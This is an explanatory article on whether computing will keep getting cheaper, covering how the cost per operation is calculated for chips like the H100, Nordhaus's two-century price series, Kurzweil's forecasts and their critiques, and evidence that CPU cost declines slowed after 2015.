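# Will computing keep getting cheaper? The long fall in the cost of computation, its slowdown, and what parallel hardware, cloud computing and software add

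## What the cost of computation is and how it is measured

The cost of computation is what a buyer pays for a fixed amount of computation. It has fallen further than almost any other price. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, estimated that it fell by a factor of about seven trillion, after adjusting for general inflation, between hand calculation in 1850 and the computers of 2006. Nearly all of that fall came after the mid-1940s. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, found that the decline slowed only in the mid-2010s, and they still call it rapid when newer kinds of chip and cloud computing are included. In 2026 the price of renting the chips that run artificial intelligence (AI) rose.

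Whether computing will keep getting cheaper depends partly on factories, electricity and markets, and partly on what we count, since the same chips on the same dates can yield quite different trends.

### Chips, and two rules about them

A transistor is a microscopic electrical switch. Chips do arithmetic with transistors wired into circuits, so a chip with more transistors can do more arithmetic at once or store more data on the chip itself. The H100, an AI chip from the American company Nvidia, has 80 billion transistors, according to NVIDIA (2022).

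A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing, with a name such as 28nm or 2nm. The number once gave the size of a feature on the chip in nanometres. It is now only a label, though a smaller number still means denser transistors. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the H100 on a process it calls 4N, and made the H100's predecessor, the A100, on a 7nm process.

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. It describes what manufacturers have achieved, and a higher count does not guarantee that each transistor gets cheaper or that programs run faster.

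For decades programs did run faster, because of a separate trend called Dennard scaling, in which smaller transistors used proportionally less power. Manufacturers could fit more transistors on a chip and raise its clock speed (the number of steps it takes each second) without overheating it. This stopped in about 2004. Very small transistors leak current, so voltages could no longer fall in step with size, and clock speeds levelled off. Transistor counts kept rising, but old programs no longer sped up just from being run on a new machine.

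A CPU, or central processing unit, is the general-purpose processor in every laptop and server. It can run any program and uses most of its transistors to finish single tasks quickly. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, has many simple arithmetic units that work in parallel. Engineers first made GPUs to draw images and later found that the same design suits AI computation, which is largely multiplying big tables of numbers. An "AI accelerator" is any chip built or adapted for that arithmetic, including the H100 GPU and Google's TPUs.

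### From the price of a chip to the cost of an operation

The usual unit of computation is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. Speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), and price-performance is the speed a buyer gets per dollar of hardware price. Price-performance can improve while chips get more expensive, as it has for AI chips. Nvidia's leading chip cost $5,700 in 2016 and $34,000 in 2022, but the later chip's price-performance was seventeen times as high, according to figures in *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware.

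Price-performance says nothing about how long the chip lasts, how hard its owner works it, or what the electricity costs. Cost per operation takes these in. Three short formulas give it:

K = P × r ÷ [1 − (1 + r)^(−L)] ÷ 8,760

E = W × q × e

Cost per operation = (K ÷ b + E) ÷ (3,600 × F × u)

K, the capital cost per hour, is the fixed annual payment that would repay the purchase price P over a service life of L years at interest rate r, divided by the 8,760 hours in a year. It includes interest because money tied up in a chip could earn a return elsewhere. E, the electricity cost per hour, is the power draw W in kilowatts, times the data centre's overhead factor q for cooling and power distribution, times the price e per kilowatt-hour. F is the chip's peak speed. Both u and b are called utilisation, but u is the share of peak speed that a real program reaches, and b is the share of hours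 in which the chip does useful work.

Epoch AI estimates that buyers in 2025 paid about $26,000 for an H100 chip on its module, without the server. The other assumptions in this example are listed below.

- **Life:** four years, with no resale value. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a leading AI chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it. Chips often go on working after that. On the other hand, one in three operators in Uptime Institute's *Data Center Capacity Growth Trends* (2026) typically replace their servers every three years.
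- **Interest:** 10% a year after inflation, the rate Nordhaus used.
- **Electricity:** the chip draws its full 700 watts, the maximum that NVIDIA lists. The overhead factor is 1.36, the average weighted by capacity in Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026). Power costs 9.64 cents per kilowatt-hour, the US industrial average for August 2026 in EIA's *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026), a US government bulletin.
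- **Peak speed:** 989 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. NVIDIA's product page has 1,979 trillion with a star, and the star stands for "with sparsity", a feature that skips zeros in networks that have them in a suitable pattern. Without it the speed is half, as the University of Tübingen notes in its own listing.
- **Utilisation:** 40% of peak speed, at every hour of the year. Patel and Nishball (2025), in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, cite 41% for Meta's training of its Llama 3 405B model on 16,000 H100s.

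The capital cost is $0.94 an hour and the electricity is $0.09. In that hour the chip does about 1.42 × 10¹⁸ operations, so 10¹⁸ operations (a billion billion) cost about $0.72. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took roughly 3.15 × 10²³ operations, which would cost about $227,000 at this rate.

| Change to the example | Cost per 10¹⁸ operations |
|---|---|
| None | $0.72 |
| Program reaches 20% of peak speed, not 40% | $1.44 |
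| Chip sits switched off half the time | $1.38 |
| Three-year life | $0.90 |
| No interest | $0.59 |
| Commercial electricity price (14.47 cents) | $0.75 |
| Rest of server, network and storage included | $0.85 |
| 8-bit numbers, still at 40% of peak speed | $0.36 |

Halving utilisation roughly doubles the cost of computation. The increase is slightly less than double because an idle chip saves electricity, which is only 9% of the total cost. If a program runs at half the speed, the cost doubles exactly, because the owner pays for the chip and its power for twice as long. Raising the electricity price by half adds less than 5% to the total.

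The row for the whole system uses a figure from Patel and Nishball of the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis. They put the full upfront cost of an eight-chip H100 server at $250,000 for a typical hyperscaler (one of the very large cloud companies), or $31,250 per chip. That implies $1.22 an hour. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 — GB200 NVL72 vs H100 Performance per Dollar*, which uses July 2026 prices, gives $1.17 for a hyperscaler that owns its H100s. The closeness of the two figures shows only that the example is roughly right. Patel and Nishball's price for the server alone, about $190,000, is $23,750 per chip, which is less than Epoch AI's estimate for the chip without a server. Big customers probably pay less than the representative buyer, but nobody publishes the contracts.

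Another way to charge for capital does not require a fixed service life. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) charge each training run for the value its chips lose during the run. They assume that an old chip loses value as fast as new chips improve, which at the rate they use is about 28% in the first year. This method separates the cost of a run from the money needed upfront to buy the hardware. By their estimates, OpenAI's GPT-4 needed $800 million of hardware, but the final training run used up only $40 million in hardware value and energy. The method also implies that faster progress makes existing chips more expensive to own, because they lose value faster, even as it makes new chips a better buy.

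### Choices that change a trend

Any estimate of how much cheaper computing gets each year depends on several choices, and two careful researchers can reach quite different figures by choosing differently.

To adjust for inflation, researchers use a price index to convert prices to the dollars of one named year, called constant dollars. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses US consumer prices. Its team chose this index, which shows what else the same money could have bought, after debating the choice at some length. Nordhaus used the price index for gross domestic product, which covers everything an economy produces, but a chart from his 2001 draft, reproduced in AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing*, used consumer prices. Epoch AI used a producer price index for the data industry in its comparison of leading GPUs.

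Over a few years, the choice between the two general indexes matters little. Even skipping the adjustment changes Epoch AI's growth rate for AI chips since 2023 only from 49% a year to 45%. An industry index could distort the result more, because if it falls as hardware gets cheaper, the adjustment removes part of the decline the study is trying to measure. Nordhaus saw a mild form of this problem in general indexes, which include computers, and he also compared the price of computation with wages. Relative to wages, the price had fallen about 73 trillion-fold since 1850, ten times as much as in constant dollars.

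Most long series use peak speed because it is easy to look up, but buyers get the realised speed. Patel and Nishball report that the share of peak speed that H100s reached in training a GPT-3-sized model rose from 34% to 54% during 2024. The chips were the same and the gain came from better Nvidia software, so a series of peak speeds would show no progress that year. Comparisons between chips can change even more when they use realised speed. By Epoch AI's figures for late 2025, Nvidia's newer GB200 offers 1.76 times the peak performance per dollar of an H100. SemiAnalysis measured the cost of running DeepSeek R1, a large language model, on both chips and found the GB200 about 7 times cheaper per unit of text at a moderate response speed and 20 times cheaper at a high one. Those results are for one model on systems that suit it, and other programs may gain much less.

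Precision is the number of bits a chip uses for each number. Using fewer bits gives coarser results but more operations per second. Epoch AI's rough rule is that halving the bits doubles the speed. The H100's peak is 67 trillion FLOP/s at ordinary 32-bit precision, 989 trillion at 16 bits on circuits that only multiply tables of numbers, and 3,958 trillion at 8 bits with sparsity. The chip's price-performance can therefore differ by a factor of 59 at the same price, depending on which peak is used.

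A trend that uses 32-bit figures for early years and 8-bit figures for later ones mixes better hardware with a change in what counts as an operation. Our World in Data avoids this by using 32 bits throughout, but this ignores how people now train AI. Epoch AI's newer series multiplies each chip's speed by the number of bits. Lower precision does bring a gain where the coarser arithmetic is good enough, but developers cannot keep lowering it forever, and AI has already gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4. In practice, halving the bits also tends to give less than the expected doubling in speed. In the GPT-3 tests of December 2024, H100s reached 54% of peak speed at 16 bits but only 39.5% at 8, so the 8-bit runs were about 1.5 times as fast.

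The measured trend also depends on which machines are counted. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* found that price-performance doubled every 2.95 years for the top GPUs of each period and every 2.07 years for the models that machine-learning researchers typically used. Other series, such as Epoch AI's spending-weighted index of AI chips, track the average purchase. At the end of 2025, the best chip in that index offered about two and a half times the performance per dollar of the average one. Epoch AI's main data collection, *Machine Learning Hardware*, leaves out CPUs, so it cannot establish a trend for general-purpose computing.

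The cost of computation also depends on whose price is used. Cottier and colleagues estimate that an H100 chip costs about $5,300 to manufacture, a fraction of what buyers pay Nvidia. The difference covers research and profit. A Google TPU ranks best in Epoch AI's index partly because Google did not sell TPUs, so Epoch AI used what Google pays its manufacturing partners instead of a purchase price. For earlier Nvidia chips, Cottier and colleagues found that a complete server cost on average 1.64 times as much as the chips in it, and they add 23% for the network between servers. Rental prices also include the cloud company's own costs and margin. When Cottier and colleagues priced training runs at public cloud rates, the runs cost about twice as much as with owned hardware, though costs grew at nearly the same rate over time.

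All these measures count operations or measure speed. Economists often prefer to time a standard task, as Nordhaus did with his standardised operations and as the SPEC suites of test programs do for CPUs. A broader measure is the fixed-capability price, which is the lowest cost of doing a given task to a given standard with any hardware and software. It can fall much faster than the cost of an operation. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on tests of language models has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year because of better chips, better algorithms and competition.

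### Converting between rates

Authors report the same trend as annual growth in price-performance, annual fall in cost, orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year, or doubling time. If price-performance grows at a rate g per year, then:

Annual fall in cost = g ÷ (1 + g)

Orders of magnitude per year = log₁₀(1 + g)

Doubling time in years = ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g)

With growth of 37% a year, the cost falls by 0.37 ÷ 1.37, or 27%, and price-performance doubles every 2.2 years.

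| Growth in price-performance per year | Fall in cost per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 0.04 | 7.3 years |
| 26% | 21% | 0.10 | 3.0 years |
| 37% | 27% | 0.14 | 2.2 years |
| 41% | 29% | 0.15 | 2.0 years |
| 49% | 33% | 0.17 | 1.7 years |
| 100% | 50% | 0.30 | 1.0 year |
| 400% | 80% | 0.70 | 0.4 years |

The 41% row is the pace of Moore's law, and the 49% row is the current rate for AI chips in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Small differences in the annual rate compound into large ones. Over ten years, price-performance grows 10-fold at 26% a year, 23-fold at 37% and 54-fold at 49%.

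Rates of growth and decline are easy to confuse because growth can exceed 100% a year, but a cost can never fall by a full 100%. Logarithmic rates can also mislead. Nordhaus reports all his growth rates as ln(1 + g), where g is the ordinary growth rate. This simplifies the arithmetic when rates are high, but the results differ from ordinary percentages. For example, he reports that the cost of computing power fell by 74.2% a year between the 1980s and the 1990s, which is a fall of 52% a year in ordinary terms.

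### Four views of what comes next

Some expect the cost of computation to keep falling much as it has since the 1940s, because a new technology takes over each time an old one nears its limits. Others hold that the long decline has largely ended for general-purpose computing, the kind that CPUs do. A third group expects the cost to keep falling at a moderate rate for work that suits AI accelerators and other specialised chips. A fourth expects demand to outrun the supply of chips, memory and electricity, making computing more expensive to buy or rent.

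## The view that the decline continues from one technology to the next

The best evidence for this view is how long the decline has lasted. Computing got cheaper with relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and microprocessors in turn, and people who expect the decline to continue see no reason why it should end with today's chips. Most of the data come from Nordhaus, who had to find a way to compare computation by clerks with computation by microprocessors.

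### A common unit for clerks and computers

Nordhaus gave hand calculation a speed of one unit. A person works at roughly that speed if they can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply two in 80 seconds. An abacus champion who beat an electric calculator in a Tokyo contest in 1946 worked at about four and a half units. Early machines did little except add, so Nordhaus compared them by how fast they added, and where a machine could not multiply he assumed that its operator added repeatedly. To put these machines on the same scale as computers, he used a formula from the computer scientist Hans Moravec, who defined computing power as the amount of information a machine delivers per second:

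Computer power = [6 + log₂(memory) + word length ÷ 2] ÷ [(7 × addition time + multiplication time) ÷ 8]

The numerator estimates the information in one operation. Word length is the number of bits in each number the machine handles. The denominator is the average time per operation in a program that does seven additions for every multiplication.

For computers from the Second World War to about 1975, Nordhaus used a formula by Kenneth Knight of the RAND research institute. The formula also counts the time for input and output. For later computers, he used test programs, including the SPEC suites, whose tasks range from playing chess to simulating car crashes. He linked the modern scores to the older scale through the VAX 11-780, a 1970s minicomputer that rates about 150 million units on that scale.

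Joining so many measures end to end could let errors build up. To check, Nordhaus timed a 1.7 GHz Dell computer doing a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. With those times, Moravec's formula gives the Dell 470 billion times the power of hand calculation. The joined index gives 410 billion, which is close enough for a comparison across 150 years.

To turn speed into cost, Nordhaus spread each machine's purchase price over its working hours. He charged 10% a year for interest and 10% for depreciation, and assumed 2,000 hours of use a year. The capital cost per hour is therefore one ten-thousandth of the purchase price, so a $1,000 computer costs 10 cents an hour plus running costs. Computers probably lose value faster than 10% a year, but because he used the same rate for every machine, an error in the rate would change the level of costs much more than the trend.

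A million units of work done by hand took a clerk 278 hours and cost $458 in 2006 dollars. By 2006 the same work cost about six billionths of a cent. In his abstract, Nordhaus puts the total improvement at a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion, depending on the standard used.

### When the fall began

Almost none of this happened before the 1940s. Statistically, the trend most likely broke in 1944, though Nordhaus could not rule out the years on either side. The table converts his logarithmic rates to ordinary ones, and each row compares the median machines of two periods.

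| Periods compared | Growth in price-performance per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Hand calculation to late 19th century | 4% | 18 years |
| Late 19th century to 1900–39 | 1% | 63 years |
| 1900–39 to 1940s | 5% | 13 years |
| 1940s to 1950s | 48% | 1.8 years |
| 1950s to 1960s | 53% | 1.6 years |
| 1960s to 1970s | 36% | 2.2 years |
| 1970s to 1980s | 33% | 2.4 years |
| 1980s to 1990s | 110% | 0.9 years |
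| 1990s to 2000–06 | 83% | 1.1 years |

The figures in the early rows are uncertain. Nordhaus found performance data for 32 technologies from before 1940 and thought the price and performance figures reasonably reliable for only 12. Estimates for the same early machine can differ by a factor of three. Errors of that size could change the first three rows a lot, but they are too small to obscure the post-war increase in price-performance, which was more than a hundred-billion-fold.

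Nordhaus's published paper puts average growth since 1945 at 45% a year in logarithmic terms, or 57% in ordinary terms. His first draft, *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus 2001), put the growth of computer power from 1940 to 2001 at 55% a year, and a revised version (Nordhaus 2002) put it at close to 50%. AI Impacts treats the 55% as an ordinary rate. If that is right, the first draft's figure is close to the published paper's 57%.

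Other long series give similar results, partly because they share some of their data. Nordhaus started from Moravec's data, but found some of them inaccurate and went back to original sources. Muehlhauser and Rieber extended another series based on Moravec's data to 2014. AI Impacts reports that price-performance in that series rose tenfold about every five years from 1940. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, in an appendix to their 2008 roadmap for emulating brains on computers, used a separate collection by John McCallum, which Nordhaus's 2007 paper also draws on for machines up to 2003. They found a tenfold gain every 5.6 years when they counted instructions and every 7.7 years when they counted floating-point operations, or growth of 51% and 35% a year.

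Still, the post-war decline is real on any of these measures, and in 2007 Nordhaus saw "no slackening of innovation" in computing.

### Kurzweil's argument

The inventor Ray Kurzweil has done the most to turn this record into a forecast. He argues that buyers want computation and do not care how many transistors deliver it, so the trend worth extending is computation per dollar. Moore's law describes only one part of that trend. Computation per dollar was rising before the transistor existed, and it kept rising as each technology replaced the last. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil concludes that it will continue to rise after transistors reach their physical limits and something else replaces them.

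He also argues that each advance in computing makes the next one easier to design, which he calls the law of accelerating returns. Without this reason, his argument would only extrapolate from past data. But the easy improvements usually come first, which works against this effect. *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025) points out that progress in technology generally can speed up indefinitely only if capabilities grow faster than difficulties do.

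Kurzweil's main chart plots the best price-performance that anyone had achieved at each date from 1939 to 2023. He writes that a dollar in 2023 bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, after inflation, and that price-performance doubles about every 16 months. The two figures are consistent, since 11,200-fold growth over 18 years is a doubling every 16 months, or 68% a year. His figure for 1969 to 2016, a 2.8 billion-fold gain, implies a doubling every 18 months.

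Kurzweil's figures for the overall increase are inconsistent. In The Singju Post's transcript of his TED talk, he starts at 0.000007 calculations per second per dollar in 1939, gives 130 billion for a Google computer and half a trillion for a new Nvidia chip, and describes the chart as a 75 quadrillion-fold increase. The increase from the starting figure is only about 19 quadrillion-fold to the Google machine but 71 quadrillion-fold to the Nvidia chip. The 75 quadrillion figure must therefore refer to the chip, and rounding of the starting figure would explain the remaining gap. In Bessemer Venture Partners' *AI escape velocity*, he pairs the Google machine with a 20 quadrillion-fold gain, which is about right. On the radio programme Science Friday, he pairs 135 billion with 75 quadrillion, which is nearly four times too much. These discrepancies don't change the trend much. Growth from 0.000007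 to 130 billion over 84 years is 56% a year, almost exactly Nordhaus's post-war average.

The Google machine is a TPU v5e, a chip that Google rented out and did not sell at retail. To plot it against older machines, one has to infer a purchase price by choosing how many hours of rent to count. In a 2018 example from AI Impacts' *Hardware and AI Timelines*, an earlier TPU offered 180 trillion FLOP/s for $6.50 an hour, which AI Impacts converted to about 1 billion FLOP/s per dollar. That implies a price of about $180,000, or a little over three years of continuous rent. Counting only one year's rent would have roughly tripled the chip's calculated performance per dollar.

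If Kurzweil used the v5e's peak speed at 8 bits, 393 trillion operations per second, his 130 billion per dollar implies a price of about $3,000. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, estimated the price at $4,730, partly from hourly rates. At that price, the chip provides 83 billion operations per second per dollar.

The venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson has extended Kurzweil's chart. In *Moore's Law over 125 years* (2023), he wrote that the computing power $1,000 buys had doubled every two years through five changes of technology, and every year for the past 35 years. The annual figure does not match Kurzweil's data, in which the gain from 2005 to 2023 is 11,200-fold. Annual doubling would have produced a 262,000-fold gain. Jurvetson's later version of the chart covers 128 years and a 10²¹-fold (a billion trillion)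 gain, or one doubling every 22 months. He thinks businesses should plan on this trend continuing for another 20 years. Computing would then become about 2,000 times cheaper at the 128-year average rate, 33,000 times cheaper at Kurzweil's recent rate, and a million times cheaper with annual doubling.

### What the charts leave out

Kurzweil and Jurvetson plot only the best machine of each date. Jurvetson acknowledges this and says thousands of unplotted machines fall below the line, including everything from Intel in the past 15 years. A chart drawn this way can keep rising while the processors that run most programs hardly improve. Coyle and Hampton, extending Nordhaus's work, did find a slowdown.

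The newest points may also use 8-bit arithmetic where older ones used 32 bits, but this changes long trends only modestly. The LessWrong post lists a 2023 AMD graphics card, the RX 7600, that did 21.4 trillion 32-bit operations per second and cost $270. That is 79 billion per dollar, not far below Kurzweil's 130 billion. A commenter there says Nvidia's $1,600 RTX 4090 does 661 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 413 billion per dollar, well above Kurzweil's supposed best. Over the 18 years from Kurzweil's starting point in 2005, the AMD card gives a doubling time of 17 months and the Nvidia card 14 months, although their figures differ fivefold. Over four years, that fivefold difference alone would look like growth of 51% a year, so short trends that mix precisions are close to worthless.

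The charts also change what counts as a machine. The early machines are whole computers, while the RX 7600 is a card that needs a computer around it. *How has the price of a computer changed over time* (2025) objects that cost per operation ignores storage and input-output, which account for most of the cost of some systems. Nordhaus gives the example of a Dell desktop that cost $809 in late 2005, when the processor inside it cost $218. A series that switched from the desktop to the bare processor would show a 3.7-fold gain even if the technology had not improved.

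The sources are harder to reconcile for the years before 1939. Kurzweil writes that the trend goes back at least to the 1880s, and Jurvetson's total implies a gain of more than 10,000 times before Kurzweil's chart begins. In Nordhaus's data, computation on the typical machine of 1900–39 was only 1.6 times cheaper than in the late 19th century. Some of the gap may come from comparing the best machines with typical ones, but that can hardly explain a factor of thousands. The data agree on the trend only for about the last 80 years.

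### Few changes of technology to learn from

How often one technology has replaced another depends on what counts as a new technology. Nordhaus dates the relay machines in his study to 1939–44, the vacuum-tube machines to 1942–61 and the first transistor machines to 1956. Microprocessors, GPUs and TPUs all compute with transistors. New arrangements of transistors can bring large gains, but the industry last changed the type of switch in the 1950s. Electronic computing has therefore had very few replacements, all within about 20 years.

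The timing of the gains only partly fits the argument. The wartime break coincides with the arrival of electronics, which is good evidence that a new technology can transform the trend. But the earlier move from mechanical to electromechanical calculators brought little improvement, and one of the two fastest periods, from 1985 to 1995, fell in the middle of the microprocessor era. Nordhaus found it striking that three decades of enormous gains had come from chips descended from Intel's 4004 of 1971, with a basic design from 1946. Most of the record is evidence of how far engineers could improve transistors, and it is much weaker evidence that a replacement will be ready when they can no longer do so.

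*Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* objects more broadly that Kurzweil picks technologies that fit his law and leaves out the many that don't. For example, *Halfway to the Singularity* notes that the fastest means of transport has hardly got faster in the 70 years since the first passenger jets. Someone in 1955 who had watched trains, propeller planes and jets succeed one another could have used Kurzweil's argument to predict, wrongly, that speeds would keep rising.

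The lack of an obvious successor does not prove that none will come. One commenter on LessWrong suggests that the next technology is usually one that people had earlier dismissed as impractical, so nobody should expect to recognise it in advance. The commenter bets on spintronics, which represents bits by the spin of electrons, and Jurvetson mentions analogue chips that compute inside their memory. But the forecast holds only if the successor also arrives on time and is cheap enough to beat chips that have had decades of refinement. A ten-year wait would break the trend even if the successor were very good.

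### Is the growth itself speeding up?

The LessWrong post argues that the decline is accelerating, with price-performance doubling in less and less time. It fits a curve of this kind, called super-exponential, to Kurzweil's data from 1900 onwards and gets a current doubling time of 0.93 years. It argues that the usual estimates of two to three years are too long because they cover a single technology, such as the GPU, whose progress follows an S-curve, starting slowly, speeding up and then levelling off. The next technology would return progress to the long-run trend. The post expects price-performance to rise about 1,000-fold between 2023 and 2030, compared with about tenfold under ordinary exponential growth.

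Even the post's own curve seems to fall short of a thousandfold gain. Doubling every 0.93 years for seven years gives a 184-fold gain, and reaching 1,000 would require an average doubling time of 0.7 years. The author admits to fitting the curve by eye and, when pressed, guesses that the gain would be at least a hundredfold.

The most useful reply comes from an AI researcher who used to design chips and who worked from Wikipedia's list of the cheapest hardware at each date. A hundredfold gain took six years from 1997, nine years from 2003, and eleven years from 2012, ending with the RX 7600 in 2023. Those are doubling times of 0.9, 1.4 and 1.7 years. The average over the whole period is almost exactly Kurzweil's 16 months, which supports a long, fast decline, but the lengthening doubling times contradict the claim that the decline is accelerating.

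The list is poor evidence, though. AI Impacts examined it in 2015, called it dubious, and could not find hardware anywhere near as cheap as its latest entry. AI Impacts' own figures for about 2011 to 2017 imply that the price performance of the cheapest 32-bit hardware would take 10 to 16 years to improve tenfold, which is 15% to 26% a year. That is well below both Kurzweil's rate and the commenter's.

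The post's author also argued that price-performance can rise without faster chips if prices fall, and that large investments should make manufacturing cheaper. Another commenter added that Nvidia's profit margins left plenty of room for price cuts. But the RX 7600, which led the list, came from AMD. The former chip designer found that AMD had kept $0.4 billion of its $23 billion revenue in 2023 as operating income, after spending $6 billion on research and development. A company in that position cannot cut prices much without also cutting the research that improves its chips. Cutting profit margins also cannot keep halving prices, because a margin can be removed only once.

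The former designer expected a slowdown while the industry moved to some new kind of device, perhaps softened by AI that helps design chips. Such AI would be the most literal form of the law of accelerating returns, and is probably the best reason to take Kurzweil's mechanism seriously.

### Forecasts and results

To his credit, Kurzweil puts dates on his predictions. *Halfway to the Singularity* describes two volunteer audits of claims from his 1999 book. Of 172 claims for 2009, the reviewers judged 42% true and 46% false, with the rest too vague to assess. Of 105 claims for 2019, they judged 24% true and 67% false. Many of the failed predictions for 2009 had come true by 2020, so he was often right about the direction of change but expected it too soon.

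His hardware forecasts have the same fault. On the schedule in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, $1,000 should have bought about 10¹⁶ calculations per second, his estimate for the human brain, by 2023. His own data for 2023 give 1.3 × 10¹⁴, about 77 times less. Even with a doubling every 16 months, $1,000 would not buy 10¹⁶ until 2031. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* finds another milestone in the same book, 10¹⁷ calculations per second for $1,000 in the early 2030s. At the same pace, that would come in about 2036.

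The forecast for the mid-2040s is much further out of reach. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second by then, which would now require a doubling every seven months from 2023 to 2045. *Halfway to the Singularity* puts the most that might be possible at around 10¹⁹, which would require a doubling every 16 months. It gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ as much more likely, which would mean a doubling every three and a half to seven and a half years, slower than in any period Nordhaus measured after the war.

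## The view that cheap general-purpose computing has stalled

Kurzweil's charts follow the best machine of each date, which in recent years has been a GPU or a TPU. People who think the long decline in cost has ended are thinking of work that still runs mainly on CPUs, such as databases, web browsers and office software. They argue that CPU speed has improved much more slowly since about 2004, and that the amount of work a dollar buys on CPUs has barely grown each year since about 2015. The evidence for slower gains in speed is strong. The evidence for a near-stall in cost comes mainly from Coyle and Hampton's figures, and the result depends a good deal on which tests they average and which years they group together.

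### Why clock speeds stopped rising

Flamm (2021), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, gives the arithmetic of Dennard scaling. A new process node cut a transistor's length and width by 30%, so each transistor took up about half the area (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). The smaller transistor used half the power and switched in 30% less time, which let the clock run about 40% faster. A chip of the same size could hold twice as many transistors, run them 40% faster and give off no more heat than before.

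Once the power savings ran out, faster clocks would have needed expensive cooling. For years the fastest chip Intel shipped ran at 4 GHz, or four billion steps a second. IBM reached 5.5 GHz in 2012 in a mainframe with advanced cooling, but its later chips ran slower.

As transistors kept shrinking, more fit on each chip. Designers used the extra ones to put several complete processors, called cores, on each chip, and they redesigned the cores to do more in each clock step. Two cores can do two jobs at once, but they speed up a single job only if a programmer can divide it into pieces that run side by side. Any part that can't be divided limits the gain, a rule known as Amdahl's law. Flamm quotes the standard textbook on computer architecture, in which John Hennessy and David Patterson wrote in 2012 that they expected parallel programming to remain difficult for years, because parallel software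 had progressed slowly over the previous three decades.

Heat also limits the use of multiple cores. Running them all at full speed can overheat a chip, so the chip slows them down or leaves some idle. Researchers whom Flamm cites projected that by 2018 up to half of a chip's cores might have to stay off at any moment.

Flamm measured the effect on Intel's desktop chips with the SPEC test programs. SPEC's integer tests use whole numbers and cover jobs such as compressing video, and its floating-point tests cover jobs such as weather prediction. The "speed" tests time one task, while the "rate" tests run several copies at once and so make better use of multiple cores.

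| Growth in performance per year | One integer task | One floating-point task | Many integer tasks | Many floating-point tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–2000 | 58% | 64% | 62% | 72% |
| 2000–04 | 33% | 34% | 47% | 40% |
| 2005–12 | 17% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 2013–16 | 17% | 24% | 24% | 25% |

Growth in single-task speed had already fallen by almost half before clock speeds levelled off, so the end of Dennard scaling cannot explain the whole slowdown. The speed of a single integer task still grows by 17% a year, doubling every 4.4 years. At that pace, the cost of computation can stall only if chips also get more expensive.

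### Matching test scores to chip prices

Coyle and Hampton combined SPEC scores with chip prices to extend Nordhaus's work to 2022. SPEC replaces its programs every few years, so they used computers tested on both versions to convert new scores to the old scale. One Cisco server scored 83 on the 2006 test of a single integer task and 9.86 on the 2017 version, so they multiplied every 2017 score on that test by 83 ÷ 9.86. This method assumes that one machine's advantage over another is the same on new programs as on old ones, which they admit may not be true.

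They then found each chip's price when new, adjusted it for inflation and turned it into an hourly cost using Nordhaus's assumptions about interest, depreciation and use. This gave between 204 and 299 observations for each of four tests. They fitted a trend to the logarithm of cost and let its slope change in 2005 and 2015. They chose 2005 because Dennard scaling had just ended, and 2015 because it made the periods roughly equal.

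Their results need converting. The table in their paper labels the rates as percentages, but they are hundredths of a factor of ten, so a printed fall of 1.4% a year is really a fall of 3.2%. These are the ordinary rates:

| Change in cost per year | 2000–05 | 2005–15 | 2015–22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many integer tasks | −44% | −22% | −11% |
| Many floating-point tasks | −45% | −21% | −9% |
| One integer task | −22% | −13% | −5% |
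| One floating-point task | −30% | −17% | +15% |
| Average of the four | −36% | −19% | −3% |

The average is the best single piece of evidence for a stall. The cost of computing halved every year and a half at the start of the century and every 3.4 years in the following decade. At the rate after 2015, halving would take 21 years.

But most of the apparent stall comes from one test, the single floating-point task. Without it, the average fall in cost after 2015 is 9% a year. The result for a single integer task is also very uncertain, since the data are consistent with anything from a 12% annual fall to a 2% annual rise. Costs still halved every six or seven years for buyers who run many tasks at once, which is how most servers are used.

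The 15% annual rise in the cost of a single floating-point task is odd, because chips got faster at it. In Coyle and Hampton's larger set of performance data, which includes machines they could not match to a price, scores on this test rose by 14% a year after 2015. If the priced chips improved at the same rate, their prices must have risen by about 31% a year, or nearly sevenfold in seven years. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI and other heavy scientific computing raised the price of chips suited to floating-point work, and that the pandemic raised it further.

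A change in the mix of machines seems at least as likely. Companies mostly use SPEC to test high-end servers, and the dozens of cores in a server chip make it expensive. Cost figures based on the speed test assign the chip's whole price to one task, which may leave many cores mostly idle. For systems with several chips, Coyle and Hampton also multiply the price of one chip by the number of chips, which they say probably overstates the cost. So the rise may reflect which machines companies tested more than what someone with a single floating-point task had to pay.

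### A stall or a pause

The choice of break years matters even more. In an appendix, Coyle and Hampton let the trend change in 2006, 2013 and 2017, years they chose from the spread of their data. With these breaks, the average cost is roughly flat from 2013 to 2017 (the estimate is a rise of 5% a year, but the true change could easily be zero). It then falls by 14% a year until 2022, a rate that would halve it in less than five years.

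| Change in cost per year, with different breaks | About 2013–17 | 2017–22 |
|---|---|---|
| Many integer tasks | −2% | −21% |
| Many floating-point tasks | −4% | −16% |
| One integer task | +3% | −13% |
| One floating-point task | +23% | −2% |
| Average of the four | +5% | −14% |

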